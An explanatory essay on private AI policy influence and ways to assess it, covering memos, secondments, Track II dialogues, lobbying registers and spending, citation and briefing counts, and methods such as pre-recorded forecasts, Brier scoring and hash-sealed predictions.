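# Behind-the-scenes AI governance work and how to assess its effects

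## What quiet AI governance work is and why it is hard to judge

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and international agreements that governments use to try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers, nonprofits, companies and think tanks try to influence these. Some do so publicly, through press interviews, open letters and published papers, but much of the effort is private. Quiet policy work means trying to shape policy through private contact with decision-makers, the content of which isn't published at the time, such as sending a memo to one official, helping with a clause or phoning a president. Outsiders see only the resulting policy and, sometimes, several people who say they were behind it, so they can't easily tell whether any of those people made a difference or whether the difference was good.

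### Forms of quiet work

The simplest form of quiet governance work is a memo written for one reader. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) describes most of the output of CeSIA, the French AI safety nonprofit he co-founded, as memos of this kind. Sometimes an institution needs wording more than advice. For example, a working group at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, was drafting a report on "red lines" for AI, meaning limits that nobody should cross. The draft covered what people must not do with AI but had almost nothing on what AI systems themselves must not do. By Segerie's account, CeSIA objected, wrote the missing section and got it included.

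Introductions and gatherings leave fewer written records. A convener can get a blunt message to officials by bringing them together with someone else who will deliver it. Briefings fall in between, because the host may disclose part of them. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists private demonstrations, specialised briefing papers and advice on request. It also names recipients, including the EU's AI Office, staff of several congressional committees and officers from US intelligence agencies. It gives the broad topics discussed, but not what Apollo asked any of the recipients to do.

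In a secondment, an outside organisation's employee works inside government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology both seconded senior staff to the British department that develops AI policy. The Blair institute hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then immediately lent them back to the same job. In Washington, a 1970 statute lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in government. The Horizon Institute has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones and others in federal agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon has told critics that the programme has no particular policy goals and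 doesn't screen fellows for ideology. Senator Ted Cruz thought outside-funded AI fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, according to 2024 letters quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Counting placements can't settle whether they were, because it doesn't show what any fellow wrote or advised.

Quiet AI governance work in foreign policy includes Track II diplomacy, which Siddiqui and colleagues define in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors from different countries, meant to build relationships and solve problems. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork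 for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the two teams met in neutral countries with money from two private foundations. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cites the consultancy Concordia AI's count of twelve such dialogues between China and the West.

Companies use the same channels. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the EU's draft AI Act. The company argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. The public learned of the paper nine months later, when Perrigo (2023) published it after freedom of information requests to the European Commission, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

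### Reasons for privacy

People who work quietly give several reasons for it, some better than others. The most common is trust. An official who can ask a naive question or try out a half-formed idea without it appearing in the news will probably make better decisions, which benefits the public. The adviser also benefits, by having trusted access that rivals don't have.

Negotiators need room to explore positions they may later drop. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue lets people test ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. This deniability plausibly serves the public when the two governments distrust each other. The justification weakens once they have reached an agreement or given up, because keeping the early ideas secret then mostly spares the participants embarrassment.

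Security is a strong reason to keep a narrow class of facts secret, such as a demonstration of how a model breaks into a bank's computers. It doesn't justify hiding that the meeting took place or what policy the demonstrator recommended afterwards. Secrecy has drawbacks even when there is a real security reason for it. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warn that a classified test for deciding which models need early review would be opaque to the public and would give officials a way to favor some companies over others.

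Stigma is another reason to work privately. In Washington, "doomer" is a put-down for people who fear catastrophe from AI, and an unnamed source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein dismissed a proposed presidential order as "just something doomers wanted." A safety group that expects this treatment has reason to keep its name off a proposal, as does the official who adopts the proposal. A technology company has the same reason if its open support would defeat an amendment. In both cases, privacy lets the idea be judged on its merits but also keeps voters from learning whose idea it was, so it mainly protects the actor and only sometimes benefits the public.

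Nobody says they keep policy documents private out of self-interest. While OpenAI's paper was unpublished, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured capitals calling for AI regulation. Perrigo shows that the company had privately sought a lighter burden for itself. The paper described OpenAI's safety measures and argued for amendments. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, which may well be true but doesn't explain why it had to stay private. A fair test of any of these reasons is to ask who would suffer if the document were published a year after the decision. In this case, it seems that only OpenAI would suffer, and only mildly.

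### Segerie's account of invisible work

Segerie moved from technical research into governance and at first found private policy work "slightly distasteful". He now spends much of his time on it, in Paris ministries, at the EU's AI Office and in UN and OECD forums. His post opens with fourteen questions of the form "who did this?", a few of which are about persuasion. Who convinced Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI carried serious risks? Who arranged for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to meet senior figures in several governments? Who briefed the US administration after Mythos arrived, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws?

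More of them are about texts and institutions. Segerie asks who set the agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, and who got rules for general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. He asks who brought chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks into a G7 declaration when the previous one had mentioned none, and who put demanding questions into the Hiroshima reporting framework, a G7 questionnaire for AI companies. He wants to know who set up the AI Office's channel for whistleblowers. Who made that office draft its Code of Practice, the guidance that accompanies the AI Act, with civil society as well as industry? The remaining questions concern names and signatures:

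- who chose the chairs and authors of the international report on AI safety;
- who chose the members of the scientific panels at the UN and the AI Office;
- who picked the consortium that runs evaluations for the Code;
- who negotiated the 2024 Seoul commitments, under which most leading companies published safety frameworks;
- who got so many companies to sign the Code.

Segerie says he can guess many of the answers but doesn't know a good number of them. He is sure that none of it happened by luck, which is easy to accept, but the list doesn't show more than that. Civil servants draft declarations and choose panel members as part of their jobs, and Segerie himself counts people inside institutions as insiders. Unknown authorship is therefore weak evidence that an outside group did the work. The list also leaves out failures, such as a memo that an official threw away, so nobody can use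 it to work out how often this kind of effort succeeds. A colleague also objected that insiders could push at all only because public pressure had created the conditions for it. Segerie partly agreed, but added that someone still had to use the opportunity.

After publication he added an edit saying that the list could read as a claim of credit, and that CeSIA "was not in the vast majority of those rooms." An organisation that depends on its reputation loses something by admitting this, so the disclaimer is more believable than a boast would have been. He does claim some narrower results for CeSIA, such as the UNESCO section and questions in the Hiroshima framework about whistleblower protection and risk thresholds.

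He writes that about 70% of what CeSIA does is invisible, and predicts that the share is "maybe 90%" for policy work inside administrations. He knows how CeSIA spends its time, but he doesn't say whether the 70% refers to hours, documents or meetings. He presents the second figure as a guess, and neither figure measures how much the hidden work achieves.

Segerie's description of three kinds of meeting may be the most useful part of the post for an assessor. In "bazooka" mode, the visitor arrives with talking points and delivers them all, assuming there will be no other chance. Segerie thinks this is tolerable in a parliament with hundreds of members but dangerous in an executive where three or four people matter and all know each other. The "useful assistant" listens, finds out what the official is working on that month, and sends a short note about it, even when the subject is far from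 the assistant's own concern. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to that concern, and the assistant has become a "trusted advisor". Segerie recognizes the risk that someone who never delivers the uncomfortable message becomes a sycophant.

The assistant's method also makes his influence hard to trace. In a typical note, by his description, he tells the official that some measure is politically safe because another official document already frames it that way. If the official then acts, the wording of the new policy matches the older document as well as it matches the note. The favours that built the relationship may also concern a different topic. Someone comparing memos with laws could therefore miss the influence entirely, or find it where it doesn't exist.

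Segerie admits that his post slides between several distinctions. They need separating, because evidence about one is easily taken as evidence about another.

- Insider or outsider is about the route. Insider work acts through officials and institutions; outsider work acts through press, public statements and campaigns.
- Visible or invisible is about what other people can see at the time.
- Executive or legislative is about the target: ministers, their advisers and agencies, or members of a parliament.

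Segerie's own examples show that insider work can be visible and that public outsider work can depend on unseen effort. ControlAI, a campaign group, has done insider legislative work by briefing more than 140 British lawmakers, and its public writing about the briefings makes that work fairly visible. The AI Office is entirely an insider institution, but it does part of its work in public. CeSIA once spent less than a day introducing Bengio to France's most-followed news YouTuber and preparing the interview, which has had more than 600,000 views. The interview was very public outsider work, but CeSIA's role in it was invisible until Segerie mentioned it.

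He favours the executive in France because the president's office and a few ministries take most of the decisions that matter there, and because the main legislation has already passed at EU level. He doesn't extend the argument to Britain, where prime ministers come from parliament and backbenchers can force the government to act. He also concedes that access to a minister's adviser can end on election day, and that insiders keep to the Overton window, the range of policies that officials can support without political cost, which may be too narrow for the problem. That possibility complicates his main measure, a count of how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations.

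Segerie thinks part of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders is technical. Insiders tend to believe that many imperfect safeguards add up to a good one. Outsiders reply that a sufficiently capable AI system with bad aims would defeat all of them by the same means. Two people can therefore agree that a memo added a safeguard to a law and still disagree about whether the memo achieved anything. Segerie ends by warning funders about legibility bias, the tendency to reward work that is easy to see and count over work that is not.

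### Counterfactual, attribution and contribution

People who argue about influence often confuse three ideas, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose a ministry is drafting a rule that AI companies must report serious incidents, and the draft has no deadline. A nonprofit sends the responsible official a memo proposing a deadline of fifteen days, and the final rule has a fifteen-day deadline.

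The nonprofit's contribution claim is that the memo helped bring about the deadline by giving the official a number and reasons to defend it. A contribution claim identifies an effort, an outcome and how the first led to the second. It allows for other causes, but it could still be false, for example if the official never opened the memo.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the memo. If the official had already settled on fifteen days after reading the rules for aviation, the memo changed nothing, even if the official thanked the nonprofit for it. If the ministry would otherwise have chosen thirty days, the memo halved the deadline. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the memo, so its effect usually has to be estimated as a change in probability. If the chance of a fifteen-day deadline was 40% without the memo and 60% with it, the memo raised that chance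 by twenty percentage points.

Attribution assigns the outcome, or a share of it, to a particular actor. This is difficult when several actors contribute, because their counterfactual effects don't have to sum to 100%. Suppose an insurers' association had pressed for the same deadline. If the official would have acted only when both groups pushed, then each group can truthfully say there would have been no deadline without it, and the two effects add up to 200%. If either group would have been enough, then removing one changes nothing, and the two effects add up to zero, even though lobbying produced the deadline. Dividing credit into shares therefore requires a rule about fairness that can't be derived from the facts of the case. A donor who adds up what several groups truthfully report can end up counting the same law twice.

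### Four obstacles to assessment

The obvious obstacle to judging this work is that much of it is hidden, and official disclosure reveals less than one might hope. The British government publishes a log of its senior officials' meetings, but not what was said in them. In the log for April to June 2025 from DSIT (2025), the department responsible for AI policy, the stated purpose of some meetings is just "Catch up". The entry for a meeting with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and an investment firm reads "Discussion regarding science funding". The people who did the work also decide which pieces to reveal, so what becomes public is not a random sample. Segerie says frankly that CeSIA's website is a showcase for building credentials. Such selective disclosure can mislead without any false statement, because an assessor sees only the evidence that favours the claim, and critics can't challenge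 bad advice that stays hidden.

Most policies also have many people trying to influence them at once. OpenAI asked EU officials to drop an amendment that could have classified systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain it. "They got what they asked for," a digital-rights advocate told Perrigo. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's lobbying could have had anything from no effect to a decisive one.

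An American case from May 2026 involved even more people. The White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, which would have created a voluntary process for government review of powerful models before release. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had talked the White House out of signing the order with help from sympathetic officials, while OpenAI supported it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cited sources who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cited some sources who mentioned that several chief executives couldn't attend. These explanations could all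 be true. If Trump was already looking for a way out, any one person's lobbying may have changed very little.

Nearly everyone who knows what happened has a stake in how it is told. Musk denied the reports about the order and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same of Zuckerberg (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Both had reason to deny the reports. The sources who blamed them may also have had motives, but readers can't judge these because the sources are anonymous. In other cases, people have an incentive to claim credit. A Blair institute employee wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan during his secondment, according to openDemocracy.

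A speaker at a public event at Brookings (2025) was "proud to say" that Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions in November 2024. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already found agreement on that principle, so it may have influenced the two governments, but the sequence is equally consistent with each government wanting the principle anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the same dialogue helped lay the groundwork for an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Yet Ryan Hass, a Brookings participant, has called the Biden administration's one attempt at official AI talks with China "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. If both accounts are right, the groundwork helped the two governments meet but achieved little more.

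The last obstacle is that success may mean something didn't happen. If an order is never signed or an amendment is never added, there is no final wording to compare with anyone's memo. The success may also be temporary. The White House released a version of the AI order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, so whoever made those calls can claim credit for at most a delay and any changes to the text. Safety work is even harder to judge. When a private warning persuades a ministry to abandon a bad plan, the public may never learn that the plan existed, and the months after a safeguard prevents an accident look just like months in which there was no danger. To tell these cases apart, an assessor has to find out what insiders expected before the decision. Drafts, emails and calendars from the time are much better evidence of this than the accounts insiders give afterwards.

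## Stating the claim and recording it before the outcome is known

Nobody can check a vague claim, even with good documents. A nonprofit could say "we helped with the law" after writing a clause of it or after having coffee with a legislator who later voted for it. A checkable claim has six parts: who acted, what they did, which official or text they tried to influence, what change they wanted, by when, and what role they played in the change.

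The nonprofit that wanted a fifteen-day deadline for reporting AI incidents might claim that on 3 March its policy director emailed a two-page memo to the official drafting clause 12, which then had no deadline, and that the ministry took the fifteen-day deadline in its June draft from that memo. An assessor can look for the email, compare the March and June drafts, and ask the official where the number came from, any of which could turn up evidence against the claim.

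The role matters because different roles need different evidence:

- *Originated.* The idea wasn't under discussion before, so the assessor needs earlier drafts and other groups' submissions.
- *Reworded.* The measure already existed, and comparing two versions shows what changed.
- *Sped up.* The assessor needs the timetable that officials were working to beforehand.
- *Blocked.* Someone must have been ready to adopt the measure. OpenAI blocked the EU amendment on systems like ChatGPT only if the European Parliament would otherwise have passed it.
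- *Protected.* Someone must have made a serious attempt to remove the measure.

People can easily claim a stronger role than their evidence supports. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), writes in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* that the group "led to" two debates in the House of Lords. Lord Hunt opens one of them by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me," according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. This is very good evidence that ControlAI helped him. To show that ControlAI led to the debate, one would also need some reason to think Hunt wouldn't have asked for the debate anyway.

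ControlAI's part in legislation is easier to check. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says only that the group worked with Sobel on it. ControlAI had a larger role in the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Sobel introduced on 8 September. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says ControlAI drew up that bill. The bill's wording supports this. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) quotes it as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", and ControlAI's own draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has the same words with one more comma.

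On its website, ControlAI had also invited parliamentarians to "table our bill", beside an endorsement in which Stephen Fry refers to the bill's introduction as still to come. The page has no date; if it did, it would be strong evidence of who had the text first.

### The ladder from activity to effect

It helps to place each claim on a scale from an organisation's own activity to effects in the world. A bill before Parliament, for example, doesn't yet change what any company does.

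| Rung | In the deadline example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The nonprofit sends its memo | Whether anyone read it |
| Access | The official reads the memo or agrees to meet | Whether the official found it persuasive |
| Uptake | The next draft has a fifteen-day deadline | Whether the deadline will survive |
| Decision | The minister signs the rule | Whether anyone will enforce it |
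| Implementation | Companies report within fifteen days | Whether the reports are any use |
| Effect | Regulators find a dangerous fault sooner and prevent harm | Whether the rule did more good than harm overall |

Success on a high rung doesn't prove success on the rungs below it either. The minister may sign a rule with a fifteen-day deadline even if nobody in the ministry opened the memo.

The ladder applies to companies as much as to campaigners. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counted more than 530 meetings on AI between the industry and British ministers from late 2024 to late 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. This count only measures access, and lgonza acknowledges that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Neither the number of industry meetings nor the number of ControlAI's briefings is enough to show that either group changed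 a policy.

Between access and uptake, an official's beliefs have to change. Segerie's later post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* divides this change into four levels. A policymaker at Level 0 knows that serious people think there is a big problem, and one at Level 1 is convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. One at Level 2 actively pushes for safety, and one at Level 3 does so even alone or at some personal sacrifice. Segerie counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, which puts them at Level 0 or 1, and roughly three at Level 3. He wants people to judge governance work by "minds moved". This measure is closer to what matters than a count of papers, but the assessor has to infer beliefs from speeches, and a policymaker at Level 3 can still lose every vote.

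Segerie also doubts that one conversation changes anyone's views much. He cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes only slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations. Politicians in a briefing may respond differently. But if he's even roughly right, a record of repeated contact with ten officials would be more informative than a list of a hundred first meetings.

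### Counting citations

One of Segerie's main measures of CeSIA's success is how often its recommendations are cited in official documents that will change a government's AI policy. A citation is public and hard to fake, and it counts as uptake, which ranks above a meeting. But Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite only language they already find acceptable. On this view, a high count is better evidence that CeSIA has adapted its recommendations to officials' views than that it has influenced policy.

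Alfour is right about the selection, and Segerie's habit of pointing officials to wording from other official documents makes it worse, because that wording is the most likely to appear anyway. But acceptable language can be missing from a text. Segerie says CeSIA's questions in the Hiroshima questionnaire were within the Overton window but that nobody had considered them. If that's accurate, the questionnaire changed because CeSIA proposed them.

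The disagreement is mostly about how likely the wording was to appear without CeSIA, so a better measure would include that probability. Suppose a group makes ten safe recommendations, each with an 80% chance of appearing in the final text whatever the group does. We would expect eight to appear even if the group had no influence, so if nine appear, the excess is one. Now suppose another group makes ten bold recommendations, each with a 5% chance, and two appear. We would expect 0.5 to appear without the group's influence, so the excess is 1.5. The bold group has far fewer successes but probably more influence, although with numbers this small the difference could be luck.

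The calculation works only if the group lists every recommendation, including those that officials ignored. If each of ten recommendations had a 30% chance of appearing without the group's influence, about three should appear even if the group had no effect. A group that reported only those three would seem to have achieved something. Someone outside the group should also help estimate the percentages, since the group benefits if they are low.

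Even a carefully adjusted citation count will miss some influence, because an official who copies a paragraph from a private memo has good reasons not to cite it. Citation counts therefore favour visible borrowing, so they are poorly suited to an organisation that says most of its work is invisible.

### Counting briefings and signatures

ControlAI's figures start at an earlier stage, with briefings. In May 2025 Leticia García Martínez, who led many of its meetings in Britain, wrote about briefing more than 70 lawmakers. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that the number had doubled by February 2026. The title slightly overstates the count, because 14 of her 140 introductory briefings were with staff only, leaving 126 with parliamentarians themselves. About a fifth of the sample came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, whose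 members can't vote on a bill at Westminster. She had held more than 150 meetings in total, so follow-ups were a small share.

Other totals count different things. Miotti's March 2026 figure of 279 lawmakers covers several countries and excludes contact with more than 90 US congressional offices. For Britain alone, lgonza reported more than 160 meetings and 125 supporters by 5 May, 93 of them at Westminster. The supporters had signed a statement that mentions extinction risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

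The success rate for the 160 meetings was 48.5%, according to lgonza, who counted only politicians who weren't already supporters when the meeting began. On those figures, perhaps 80 of the 125 signatures followed a meeting, and about 45 came by email or before a meeting started. Dividing all 125 signatures by 160 meetings would give a misleadingly high rate of more than three in four. The result is still impressive for a team of about three people who began with no contacts in Parliament.

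The choice of start date can also change which campaign appears to have recruited faster. lgonza counts ControlAI's supporters from December 2024 and gets about 94 a year, slightly more than the roughly 87 MPs recruited in a year by a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership. García Martínez says that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, and counting from then gives about 75 a year, fewer than the referendum campaign. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They also warn that signatures aren't policy impact and that some signatories might have reached similar views without a briefing. García Martínez herself names the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress as other causes.

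When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians then signed it. Because people who knew Parliament had predicted otherwise, the signatures suggest that ControlAI was asking for something outside the Overton window as insiders saw it, which a citation count wouldn't show. The evidence would be stronger if ControlAI had published those predictions when it heard them. Instead, readers have to rely on García Martínez's memory of which people doubted her and how strongly.

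In September 2026, on the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to ask the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek an international agreement. Stan reported that the government refused to back the bill, which was due for its next debate on 13 November. Private members' bills such as Sobel's very rarely become law.

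The G20 request fared better. Less than two weeks after the letter, Burnham told reporters that Britain would use its presidency to try to broker a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). ControlAI had helped to organise political pressure for a ban and published the letter, and the prime minister then did one of the two things requested in the letter.

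That match is weak evidence of influence. In September Burnham said that warnings from people knowledgeable about AI had made him think again. In November he cited conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories. He mentioned neither the letter nor ControlAI, though a prime minister has little reason to credit campaigners whose bill he has just rejected. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's Office by May 2026, but Burnham took over only in July, so the briefing went to his predecessor's staff. His plan also lacks the ban that ControlAI wants. He proposed that humans keep control of AI, developers report incidents and independent experts check the developers' work.

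### Keeping a record

The letter's effect would be easier to judge if ControlAI had written down on 10 September how likely Burnham was to announce a G20 initiative by the end of the year, with the letter and without it. If its staff had written 60% and 55%, they would have been claiming very little, whereas 60% and 10% would have been a large claim, and others could have challenged the 10%. Recording the estimates beforehand matters because, after the announcement, nearly everyone involved will remember having expected it or caused it.

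Any organisation can keep such a record, whether it's a two-person nonprofit or a company's lobbying department:

1. Before making contact, staff write the claim in its six parts and save the current official text. They note who else is asking for the same change and what the official already thinks.
2. They set a deadline and forecast the chance of the change with their effort and without it.
3. On the day of each meeting, call or memo, they log who took part, what they asked for and how the official responded. They log favours on unrelated topics too, because these may explain later access.
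4. They save every draft they send or receive as a separate dated file and never overwrite one.
5. At the deadline they record what happened. Memos without a reply, rejected wording and advice that they now think was wrong go on a list of failures.

For CeSIA's work at UNESCO, a record like this would contain the draft without a section on AI behaviour, the section that CeSIA sent, and the next draft with that section included. An assessor could then check Segerie's claim in an hour, whereas readers now have to take it on trust. The record wouldn't show whether someone else at UNESCO would have added such a section if CeSIA hadn't.

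The forecasts need scoring. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower averages are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A good score shows that the group understands how a ministry behaves, but not that the group changes what the ministry does.

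Once the group has sent the memo, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened without it. The best substitute is probably to have an outside forecaster, who knows the policy area but not which changes the group is seeking, estimate how likely each change on a list is. The list includes some changes the group plans to leave alone, and the forecaster's accuracy on these helps show how far to trust the other estimates.

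A full record takes time, and it can embarrass an official if it leaks. Staff can use job titles instead of names and store the list matching them separately. Organisations will most want to skip the list of failures, since funders might see it as a sign of incompetence. But without that list, nobody can tell whether five successes came from six attempts or from sixty.

### Sealing a forecast

A group that can't publish its forecasts can use a hash function to prove later that it made them in advance. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a very different string, and nobody has published a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string or to find two texts that produce the same string.

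1. The group writes out its forecast in full, with the probability, the deadline and the date on which it will reveal the text.
2. It adds a long random string, say 32 characters. Otherwise an outsider who suspected that the forecast was about a reporting deadline could hash the likely sentences until one matched.
3. It runs the text and the random string together through the hash function and publishes the resulting 64 characters. They should go somewhere that the group can't edit or backdate, such as a newspaper notice.
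4. It keeps the exact file, since even an extra space would spoil the match.
5. After the deadline it publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published characters.

A match proves that the text existed when the hash appeared and hasn't changed since, but not that the group influenced the outcome. An official may have told the group what the next draft would contain, in which case a perfect forecast shows only good access. Sealing the memo itself is often more useful, particularly if its wording is unusual. If that wording later appears in a law, the group can show that it had the words first, though it still needs an email or a witness to show that the official received them.

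Sealing fails if the group can choose which forecasts to open. Suppose it seals seven forecasts, one for each of six deadlines (five, ten, fifteen, twenty, thirty and sixty days) and one for no deadline. When the ministry chooses fifteen days, the group opens that forecast and doesn't mention the other six. The hash is genuine and the date is correct, but the forecast is worthless as evidence, because the group would have had a correct forecast to show whichever of those results occurred. Readers can't detect this from the unopened hashes, which look like random characters.

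The simplest remedy is to put all of a quarter's forecasts in one file and publish a single hash for it. A reader then needs the whole file to check any of it, so the group can't reveal only the forecasts that came true. Numbering the files and publishing the hashes on fixed dates stops the group from dropping a bad quarter unnoticed. It could still run a second series under another name, so someone outside the group should keep a list of everything it has sealed. When officials' identities have to stay secret, that person can also read the full file and publish only the number of forecasts, their probabilities, and how many came true.

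## Finding documents that private work leaves behind

Few organisations log their meetings and seal their forecasts, so an assessor usually has to start from documents that the law requires others to publish or keep. It makes sense to begin with those that are free online, then use the names and dates in them to request specific unpublished ones. A ministry can easily refuse a request for everything it holds about AI, but it is much harder to refuse one for the memo that a particular company brought to a meeting on 3 March.

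### Lobbying registers

Registers of lobbyists show who is trying to influence a government, but the American, EU and British ones cover very different people.

| Register | Who must register | What they disclose | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | Organisations that spend over $16,000 a quarter on their own lobbying; firms that earn over $3,500 a quarter from a client | Each quarter: total spending or income, lobbyists' names, topics, and the chambers and agencies they contacted | Officials' names, dates, what the lobbyist asked for, and people who rarely lobby |
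| EU | Anyone who wants to meet commissioners or Commission managers, whatever they spend | Each year: the laws they follow, and a cost range or total budget | Spontaneous meetings, and lobbying of national governments at home |
| UK | Businesses above the sales tax threshold (£90,000 a year) that contact ministers or permanent secretaries for paying clients | Each quarter: clients' names | In-house lobbyists, spending, topics, and contact with MPs or other officials |

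The American register gives the most detail about money, but its descriptions of topics can be very broad. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one of its topics for the second quarter of 2026 as matters related to AI, reliability, cybersecurity, infrastructure and national security. Another organisation's entry is much more useful because it listed "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" and several bill numbers, but the law doesn't require anyone to state whether they supported a bill.

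Lobbying disclosures don't record specific requests. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) alleges that Meta worked behind the scenes to add legal immunity for its industry to a child safety bill. Meta disclosed that it lobbied on online child safety, but the disclosure didn't reveal the alleged proposal.

The American definition of a lobbyist also leaves out some of the most influential people. It covers only those who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. A chief executive who phones the president twice a year falls far below the 20% threshold. If Musk or Zuckerberg did talk Trump out of signing the AI order in May 2026, neither needed to register the call.

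The US exempts written answers to officials' requests for specific information, and the EU exempts facts, data or expertise that an institution directly requests. This is reasonable, since a ministry should be able to ask an engineer how a model works without the engineer counting as a lobbyist. But Segerie's "useful assistant" spends months becoming the person officials call with questions, and by then much of the advice may be exempt.

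The British register is the narrowest, because a company's own employees never have to register. In 2020 David Cameron, a former prime minister, texted ministers on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company that employed him. The registrar concluded that he did not have to register because he was an employee. The same rule exempts the policy staff of OpenAI, Google and ControlAI.

### What the lobbying figures measure

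Four years ago Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), compared with $7.1 million for Meta, $4.4 million for Amazon and $2.9 million for Google. Anthropic and OpenAI both set new records in the second quarter. Issue One and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) give these figures for it:

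| Company | Axios | Issue One |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | nearly $6 million |
| Google (Issue One counts its parent, Alphabet) | $3.57 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the US watchdog POGO, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million.

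POGO may be adding the income that outside lobbying firms report separately. A company's own total should already include what it pays those firms, so this would count some money twice. Anyone who compares POGO's third-quarter figure with Issue One's second-quarter figure will find a 70% jump, most of which comes from the change of source.

Safety groups lobby too. According to the lobbying tracker Legis1, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, has lobbied on AI-related government spending and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets sexual images shared without consent. The group didn't name any particular bills for its latest round of lobbying.

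Federal filings also miss most work in state capitals, because states keep their own registers. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that two safety groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in early January. The timing is only weak evidence of coordination, because Nebraska's legislature starts its session in early January and two unconnected groups could easily have picked the same week.

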